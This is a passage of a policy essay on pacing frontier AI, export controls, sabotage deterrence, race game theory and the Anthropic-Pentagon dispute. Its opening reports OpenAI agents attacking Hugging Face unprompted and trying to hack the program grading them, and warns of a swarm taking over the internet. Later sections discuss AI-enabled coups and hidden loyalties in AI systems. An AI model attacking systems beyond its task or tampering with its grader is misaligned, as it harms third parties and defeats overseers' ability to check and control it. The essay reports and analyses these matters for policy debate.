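Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

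He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

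His plan has three steps, each with a larger group of actors:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
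3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, but not the second, even with every competitor's consent, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves. Amodei therefore wants governments to facilitate the discussions and grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The third step would be up to governments. The plan never has one company deciding for the others, so in terms of who acts, it is much closer to a pivotal process than to a pivotal act.

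Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all expressed support for the proposal, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The two governments that matter most, the American and the Chinese, did not support it. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Critch had expected impressive demonstrations to persuade influential outsiders to support regulation. The demonstrations in 2026 changed many people's minds, but they did not persuade Trump.

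Karpf thinks the industry should not set its own pace. He points out that banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator doing similar work in the same office for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accountants who were supposed to check its books. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any of it later.

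Some evidence already supports his scepticism. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi called the promise of employee-like access excellent, but found that by December the companies were giving evaluators less than that, partly to protect their intellectual property.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, gives governments a larger role than Part 1 did. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let government block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally. The legislation would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

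Anthropic took some smaller steps on its own. It postponed the main training run of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. It also moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to alignment and security.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median results from the group's model:

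| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

The postponement achieves so little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and all the figures are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that one company's restraint cannot gain the year or two that Amodei wants. Competition gives the fastest actor too much influence over when something happens, much as the unilateralist's curse gives the most optimistic actor too much influence over whether it happens at all.

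### Whether pacing replaces the lead or depends on it

Amodei presents pacing as compatible with the democratic lead. He wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead, and in November he repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while it seeks agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September essay also backed stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

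In this plan, the leader gives up some of its lead to pace AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise lists a longer American lead as a way to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations.

People disagree about how much time the American lead allows for extra testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6–7 months behind, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. But the article argues that Chinese laboratories keep up by distilling American models, copying methods that American laboratories have already proved, and picking up ideas that leak out, and that without this help they would be 13–14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for six months of extra tests, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly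 change.

However, holding back releases does not slow the development of the models that companies use internally, and those are the ones that could speed up AI research. Limiting companies' compute would slow it. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead without ending it, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each step took ten times as much, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would fall back by only about a third of a step. On this view, the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for a deal with China.

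Lifland disagrees because he thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, longer than any plausible American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to hold China back. This last resort is a version of the democratic lead. He and Amodei disagree about which plan to try first, and the answer depends mostly on how long alignment will take.

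Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in arguing for a lead and warning about loss of control in the same essay. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei's answer is pacing, which is meant to give time to learn how to keep control, but this works only if the lead lasts until that has been learned.

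thezvi would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. The answer would show whether Amodei wants a lead for its own sake or only because there is no agreement to pause. If he said yes, he should be willing to give up the lead in exchange for China's consent. thezvi presumes that Amodei would say no, because his other two reasons for continuing, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply if China agreed to stop.

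## What is done to rivals: coercion with and without destruction

States outside a democratic lead will judge it mainly by what it does to them, however many governments take part. The possible measures against them range from refusing to sell chips to destroying data centres. Anthropic and Amodei endorse most of the milder measures and propose none of the most violent.

### A scale of measures

The table puts the measures in order of force.

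| Measure | Effect on the rival | Position of Anthropic and Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools | It keeps what it has but grows more slowly | Both endorse it |
| Blocking and punishing distillation | It loses a cheap way to copy abilities | Both endorse it |
| Bargaining from strength | It accepts terms it would otherwise refuse | Both endorse it |
| Using intelligence services against its government | The state becomes weaker from within | Amodei endorses it |
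| Gaining military superiority | It becomes vulnerable to threats | Amodei endorses it and Anthropic implies it |
| Sabotaging or bombing its AI projects | It loses property and perhaps lives | Neither proposes it |
| Melting every GPU on Earth | Everyone loses their AI chips, including bystanders | Neither proposes it |

The order reflects the kind of force, not the amount of harm. A ten-year embargo could harm a country far more than a cyberattack that shuts down one data centre for a week.

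In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that refusing to sell chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to China is perhaps the most important single thing democracies can do. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Anthropic also asks governments to "punish and disincentivize" distillation, which goes further than closing the accounts of customers who break the rules.

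Anthropic is less specific about bargaining. It expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China, but it does not say what the United States should do if China refuses.

Amodei's essay goes further than Anthropic's policy paper, saying that democracies should be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He mentions this in a single clause and doesn't name methods or targets. It could mean helping dissidents get round censorship, which many people would welcome, or sabotaging a ministry's computers. If the target were an AI laboratory, it would be the covert sabotage listed near the bottom of the table.

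He also argues that democracies can ultimately defend themselves against autocracies only if they "match and outclass them militarily". Anthropic's paper is milder and describes an overwhelming advantage in AI as a deterrent to aggression. But such an advantage deters an attacker only if it could be used to hurt him, so the paper's argument depends on military strength that it never explicitly calls for.

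Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. Because much of that repression would happen inside China, the coalition would need a way to influence how China governs its people. He also describes a stronger position, without clearly adopting it, that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read this could reasonably suspect that the coalition wanted to end his government, not just slow his AI labs.

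Neither Amodei nor Anthropic proposes attacking Chinese AI projects. Early in his essay, Amodei warns against thinking that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because this attitude leads to a backlash. He thinks there is a decent chance that "much more significant action" will eventually be justified, if there is stronger evidence of danger. He is writing there about regulating AI, so it would be unfair to read the remark as support for attacks abroad.

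Yudkowsky's GPU example belongs at the end of the scale because it would affect everyone, though it might not be the deadliest measure. A missile strike on one data centre could kill more people than nanomachines that carefully melted chips, but it would leave the world's other computers intact. Yudkowsky later proposed something narrower. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts, he called in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This is more violent than anything Amodei recommends, but the members would have to stop their own AI development too, whereas Amodei's coalition would keep building.

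### Is refusing to sell a chip coercive?

Supporters of export controls can reply that a country destroys nothing by keeping its own goods. After a new control takes effect, Chinese laboratories still own all the chips they had and are free to make more. Governments have long restricted sales of weapons and of the materials needed to make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, treats controls on AI chips as part of this tradition.

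An embargo is also easier to reverse than physical destruction. A government that has misjudged China can start issuing export licences again, but it cannot restore a melted chip or bring back people killed in an air strike. Reversibility matters a great deal when nobody knows how dangerous the next generation of AI will be.

The right to choose one's customers justifies refusing to sell one's own goods, but getting other sellers to refuse the same customers needs a better reason. The American rule of November 2026 needs such a reason because it puts duties on data-centre operators in other countries, some of whom would have rented chips to Chinese companies without asking who was using them.

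A measure can be coercive without being violent, as Critch recognised when he described laboratories shutting down their competitors "even if nonviolently". Coercion means limiting what another party can do, or threatening to, so that it does not act as it would have chosen. The owner of the only well in a desert can make a thirsty traveller agree to almost anything by refusing to sell water, though he destroys nothing. Export controls exist to stop China from building the AI it wants. If China stopped selling a mineral that American factories could not get elsewhere, and said it was doing so to make them fall behind, Americans would probably call that coercion.

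A measure can be coercive without being wrong. Controls on bomb-grade uranium are coercive, and most people support them. But because chip controls are coercive, their supporters need to show that the danger justifies them. Owning the chips is not a sufficient reason. Amodei accepts a similar burden when he writes about regulating companies at home. He warns that government action can coerce people who doubt the risks, and adds that there is some chance they are right.

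Military superiority is more clearly coercive than an embargo, because it influences other states only through what its owner might do with it. Strategists distinguish between deterrence, which uses a threat to stop somebody from acting, and compellence, which uses a threat to make somebody act. A coalition that says "do not invade Taiwan" restricts only a government that would otherwise invade. If it uses the same forces to get a better trade agreement or a change in Chinese domestic policy, it is compelling a country that may not have attacked anyone. In its paper, Anthropic expects the lead both to deter aggression and to produce "favorable terms", so the lead would probably involve both deterrence and compellence.

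### An embargo that leaves a rival defenceless

If the embargo worked perfectly and never ended, it would stop China from buying, renting or learning to make advanced chips while the coalition's AI kept improving, without anyone damaging Chinese property.

On Amodei's own account, China would then be unable to defend itself. He argues that drones, cyberdefence and other protections against powerful AI will work only for a country that has "comparably powerful AI". He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. China's government would have to do whatever the coalition asked, even though nothing had been destroyed. Melting China's chips would have put the country in much the same position, but faster.

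Not every refusal to sell weapons is coercion. The United States does not coerce Costa Rica by declining to sell it nuclear bombs, because it does not try to stop Costa Rica from defending itself or ask for anything in return for leaving it alone. An embargo is much more like disarmament when it is meant to keep one particular country from getting a defence, it closes off the alternatives, and the stronger side uses that country's weakness to set terms.

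Amodei proposes a temporary embargo. He thinks democracies can deny China the chips for only a few years, after which it will make its own. If China could catch up afterwards, the embargo would be an ordinary, though severe, use of economic power.

However, he also expects powerful AI to arrive during those few years, and its first owner might gain the runaway advantage he warns about, so a temporary embargo could leave China permanently defenceless. The claim that export controls are harmless is therefore least convincing if powerful AI is coming soon, which is also when the controls are most urgent. A supporter could still argue that this outcome is better than Chinese domination, or that the coalition should promise not to abuse its position. Both arguments are reasonable, but they treat the embargo as coercion that can be justified.

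### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

A state that expects to become defenceless may act before that happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Wang had published the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier and now leads AI development at Meta.

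*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could begin with espionage and then secretly interfere with a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks and eventually strike the data centres. No powerful state would make an open bid for dominance, because each would know that its rivals could do this. The paper presents MAIM partly as a description of existing relations between states and partly as something states could make more stable. It denies advocating attacks and contrasts its approach with melting all the GPUs.

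*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar situation, which it calls the "Threat of Sabotage" and presents as a possible default. The methods it lists include poisoning a rival's models and attacking the chip supply chain. It notes that the threat alone might be enough if it led governments to police their own laboratories and avoid provocative projects.

MAIM and the democratic lead both use pressure on rivals, but for different purposes. As MIRI summarises it, a state under MAIM limits AI development at home and uses the threat of sabotage "to coerce rivals to do the same". This would be more forceful than export controls but also more equal, because no country, including the United States, would be allowed to win. A system that reliably stopped every dangerous project could have the same effect as a pivotal act, with several hostile governments enforcing it.

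MIRI points out that this works only if states can see when a rival is approaching the dangerous level and can stop it in time. Both are hard. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look from outside like one that will produce a better chatbot. Sabotage may also only delay the rival, which can repair the damage and try again somewhere more secure.

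Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical too. The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. It argues that the uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely and encourage constant conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

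Mutual sabotage may well be unstable, as the critics argue, but this does not help the case for a democratic lead. If it is unstable, a coalition that seeks dominance has more reason to worry about how its rivals will react, because a rival may attack even if its attack makes everyone less safe.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a similar warning in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). They accept, for the sake of argument, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what China or Russia would do if they learned that the United States was about to build it.

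On these assumptions, an American ASI would threaten the survival of both countries, because it could disable the nuclear forces that protect them. Both countries would have reason to attack while those forces still worked. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, so they might prefer cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman write that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives both governments clear reason for concern.

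They list three ways in which the United States might build ASI without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand how important ASI is. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- It might hide the project. But rivals could watch its data centres, energy use and supply chains, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
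- Its rivals might think they could win. But this requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying also creates a dilemma. If China can steal American research, the lead will disappear. If American security is too good for that, China may conclude that force is its only option.

The last item in the list is awkward for Anthropic, which wants a lead of 12 to 24 months partly so that companies have time to be careful, since a close race makes accidents more likely. But China would also see from such a lead that it was going to lose, which may give it more reason to attack.

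The evidence that a losing state would attack is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly started a direct military conflict. Players do not have to live with the war that follows, so actual leaders might be more cautious. Leaders might also recognise the danger too late to act.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to a sudden, decisive leap. They distinguish a race to ASI from the more usual American policy of keeping a general technological advantage, and they do not think that policy requires such a race. Anthropic could say that its proposals belong to the general policy, since chip controls and exports of American AI would make sense even if progress were gradual. Amodei can less easily give this answer, because he expects an AI "country of geniuses" and wants the coalition to have military superiority when it arrives.

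A war could also start over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC is essential to the American supply of advanced chips, so such a war could destroy much of the lead that the coalition was trying to protect.

### Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence

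Amodei considers nuclear weapons as a defence against an autocracy with powerful AI, and concludes that democracies should not rely on them. An AI might find ways to locate and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. The autocracy might also conquer a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any moment when a nuclear response clearly made sense. Even if the weapons still worked, an attacker with a drone swarm might bet that its victim would not start a nuclear war to stop it.

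Amodei isn't certain of any of this, but he considers the stakes too high to risk it. A Chinese general could reason the same way about American AI. Amodei wants democracies to respond to their doubts by getting ahead in AI and making their nuclear forces more secure. China may be unable to get ahead, particularly if the coalition denies it chips, in which case it would have to protect its weapons better or stop the American project.

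A lead in AI becomes both more valuable and more dangerous to seek as nuclear deterrence becomes more doubtful. If deterrence holds, China has less need to attack, but the coalition also cannot expect its lead to give it control over China. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote, writing that different opinions about how well nuclear weapons still deter could make conflict less stable.

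### A two-player game

The forum post *Claim* models the choice between racing and holding back as a game in which two equally capable countries each choose once. If neither races, both get 0. If either races, there is a chance of a catastrophe, which gives both −1. If no catastrophe occurs, one country wins, with even odds if both raced.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.3, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −0.5. A country that races alone can expect:

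0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.40

If both race, each can expect:

0.7 × (½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5)) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.125

Suppose instead that winning is worth only 0.3 and losing 0.2, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits and leaves the loser alone. The table gives one country's expected result in each case.

| What the countries do | Win = 1, lose = −0.5 | Win = 0.3, lose = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
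| It races alone | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Only its rival races | −0.65 | −0.16 |
| Both race | −0.125 | −0.125 |

When losing is painful, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.40 rather than 0 if the rival doesn't race, and −0.125 rather than −0.65 if the rival does. Both countries therefore race, although both would do better if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

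When the winner shares, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since racing alone would leave it 0.09 worse off. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival races gets −0.125 if it races too and −0.16 if it holds back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint but will race if it thinks the other is racing. They think it describes the real situation between the United States and China.

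With these numbers, each country does better by holding back as long as the chance that its rival is racing is below 72%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that an agreement could work with imperfect inspections. They think inspections would be fairly easy, because with current methods an ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

The total value of a safe race is 0.5 in both columns, so the columns differ only in how the winner and loser divide it. The carrot in Amodei's 2024 plan makes losing less painful, which makes restraint easier. The stick has the opposite effect if the rival expects the coalition to use it. A promise to share would help only if China believed it, and China might not trust a much stronger coalition to keep its word.

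The result also depends on the size of the risk. In the second column, racing alone becomes worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below about 23%. An official who put it at 10% would race in either case. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will race.

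*Claim* uses the game to argue that credible plans for a pivotal act may themselves encourage a race. The version above assumes that the first safe AI immediately takes control of all other AI development, so the world runs the risk of catastrophe only once. Without a pivotal act, both projects might continue, and the risk if both countries race would rise to:

1 − 0.7² = 51%

Each country could then expect about −0.39 from a mutual race. In the first column, this is still better than letting the rival race alone, but in the second it is much worse, so each country should hold back even if its rival does not. A plan for a pivotal act makes joining a race more attractive by making it less dangerous. If two countries are going to race anyway, though, a pivotal act lowers the chance of catastrophe from 51% to 30%. The author says the results were not carefully checked, but the arithmetic for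 these numbers is correct.

### What the game leaves out

Real countries differ in capability and disagree on the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, presents a fuller model with a gap between the two countries, a variable advantage for the winner, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allows a catastrophe to be many times worse than a victory is good. That last change matters a great deal, because if a catastrophe counted as −10 in the simple game, racing alone would yield −2.3 even in the first column.

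They found four possible results. Both countries may pause, both may race, or they may face the trust dilemma. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it is far ahead and fears a catastrophe, while the other country sees a chance to overtake it and races.

In the model, racing is most likely when the countries are almost level, which supports Anthropic's argument that a close race is dangerous. But a larger advantage for the winner also makes racing more likely. Chip controls could therefore reduce racing by widening the gap, while open plans for military superiority could increase it by making defeat more frightening. Nothing in the model implies that these effects cancel out, and a coalition could pursue chip controls without openly planning for military superiority.

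Both models also leave out sabotage. Suppose a country is too far behind to win, but can launch an attack that would certainly stop its rival's project. The attack has some chance of starting a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. In the first column of the table, the weaker country expects −0.65 if it does nothing, so attacking is better if the chance of war is below 65%. In the second column it expects −0.16, so attacking is better only if the chance of war is below 16%.

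## Who authorises it: states, voters and the people outside the coalition

Most people accept that a government may embargo a rival or build an army. A company that raised an army, or broke into a foreign laboratory's computers, would be committing a crime. Defenders of the democratic lead can use this difference to answer the charge that it is a pivotal act under another name. Both plans may put pressure on rivals, but elected governments would carry out the democratic lead, while an unelected laboratory would carry out the pivotal act of melting the world's chips.

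### The argument from state authority

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the main thing AI companies lack for seizing power is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He was explaining how dangerous companies are, but the remark also suggests a defence of the strategy they recommend:

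1. States may lawfully restrict trade and defend themselves.
2. Voters can remove an elected government that uses these powers badly.
3. A company has no right to use such powers, and the public cannot vote out its chief executive.
4. A lead that governments pursue through law therefore differs in kind from a laboratory's private act.

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is different from the power to enforce them. A laboratory with the first AGI might have that power without the right. Someone can therefore consistently support a government embargo on Chinese laboratories and condemn an American laboratory that sabotages them.

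Arbital's definition of a pivotal act does not mention authority, so the argument does not settle whether the lead is one. If Congress passed a law ordering the army to melt every GPU on Earth, melting them would be as pivotal as if a laboratory had done it in secret. The argument could still show that a democratic lead may be legitimate even where it resembles a pivotal act.

### What states may do to one another

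The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets its members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack. Chip controls and defensive weapons fit these rules fairly well, though governments disagree about what the security exception covers.

The UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use. A country may own better weapons than its neighbours, but it may not threaten to use them against a neighbour that has attacked nobody and has only rejected its terms on AI. Whether the entente's plan stays lawful therefore depends on what the coalition does when a rival refuses its terms.

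### Whether voters can take the power back

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI can develop from a toy into a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress may take to pass a law.

Elections are no faster, since Americans next choose a president in November 2028 and Anthropic expects transformative AI by that year. If a government gained a commanding lead in 2027 and used it immediately, voters could judge the decision only afterwards. Democracies handle most policies this way, which works when a new government can repeal what the old one did, but works badly for a war or any use of AI that leaves the rest of the world unable to resist.

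Voters also need a government that still depends on them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

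- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone.
- Somebody builds a hidden loyalty into an AI system, and the government or army then adopts it without knowing.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A democratic lead makes the last of these more likely unless the government shares its access to the best models. If American AI is two years ahead of China's, the few officials and executives who control those models may also have much better AI than Congress, the courts and the opposition. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several institutions access to the most advanced systems, training AI to refuse to help with a coup, and checking models for hidden loyalties. A country could do all of this and still keep its lead over China.

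Amodei shares their worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own people, and he wants great caution about fully autonomous weapons, which he thinks democracies may need for their defence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he turned these limits into proposals for American law:

- Fully autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts and legislation as well as to commanders, perhaps through a legal panel with an "off switch".
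- Neither the army nor the police could use such weapons inside the United States.
- Agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, which current law allows.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

These limits would make the second step of the argument much more convincing, but the government they are meant to restrain would have to pass them. Amodei wants democracies to adopt them while seeking the lead, so a government could obtain the drones and the data centres years before Congress closed the loopholes.

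### People without a vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. The coalition would include other democracies, but billions of people would still live outside it, and some of its decisions would affect them more than they affected its own voters.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that rules are legitimate only if "those expected to comply have had some part in shaping the rules". He points out that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits, although countries with weak hospitals and poor cyberdefences would suffer most from an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack. He prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, because governments created them for rivals as well as friends.

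The treaty is less equal than this suggests. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids every other member to build nuclear weapons. But the other members agreed to this in return for promised help with civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Amodei's coalition would also be voluntary. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and any country that met the coalition's standards could eventually join, though latecomers would be accepting rules they had no part in writing.

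A defender might answer that governments affect foreigners all the time without giving them a vote. When Brazil raises a tariff, American farmers lose money and have no say, but few people think this makes the tariff illegitimate. Amodei, however, compares a nation with powerful AI that faces one three years behind to an army of Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. If the advantage is that large, the comparison with a tariff fails. A smaller advantage would give outsiders less reason to complain, but it would also make the lead worth much less.

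Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government, so giving Beijing a say would not give them one. That is a good reason not to treat Beijing's consent as theirs, but it does not entitle Washington to decide for them. At most, the coalition could claim to serve their interests better than the Communist Party does. A laboratory planning a pivotal act could defend itself in the same way, since people in every country would benefit from not being killed by an AI.

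In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers in Shanghai make a related criticism. Anthropic would not let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The researchers argue that these two "red lines" mainly protect people in the United States, and that a universal principle of safety would also cover military and intelligence work abroad. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations.

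The Fudan researchers are clearly right about surveillance, because Anthropic's limit applies only to spying on Americans. They are less convincing about weapons, because the American military fights mostly abroad, so a refusal to supply autonomous weapons protects foreigners more than Americans. That protection may not last, since Amodei's stated reason for refusing was that current AI is too unreliable for such weapons, and the permanent ban he proposes covers only their domestic use. The researchers do not apply the same test to Chinese companies, which would probably do no better, but that would not protect foreigners from being targeted with American AI.

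### Companies that help to write the rules

Companies supply much of the evidence on which officials act, and some of the proposals, so company and state are less separate than the third step of the argument implies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked closely with the US government for ten weeks on the approach behind an executive order on advanced AI, which Trump issued on 2 June. Amodei published his essay alongside two Anthropic policy proposals, one on testing advanced models and one on job losses, and promised them "substantial financial backing".

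The Fudan researchers suspect commercial motives. On 1 June, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Three days later it called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. The researchers also quote David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, who accused the company of using fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Ryan, by contrast, thinks the same proposals deserve attention because a developer with good commercial reasons to avoid regulation is asking for more of it.

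Both could be partly right. A rich company can bear the expense of compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor can, but a law that lets officials block a dangerous model could also block Anthropic's most valuable product. Officials in any technical field need advice from the companies they regulate, but when they cannot check that advice, their approval adds little to the company's own judgement, which weakens the state-authority argument. OpenAI has written that elected governments, rather than any company or interest group, should determine the pace and rules of AI development. To do that, governments must be able to decide against the companies.

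The US government showed twice in 2026 that it would act against Anthropic. These disputes also tested whether Anthropic would defer to the government when the government wanted something the company opposed.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It objected to a private supplier deciding how the military could use a tool it had bought.

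According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts and label it a "supply chain risk". They also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. But he accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions.

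The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Officials had previously kept this label for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon used two different laws to apply it, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

- **California, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports her finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. An internal Pentagon memorandum had raised the company's risk level because it talked to the press.
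- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. In ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepts that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but says the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing. The dispute was still unresolved in late November.

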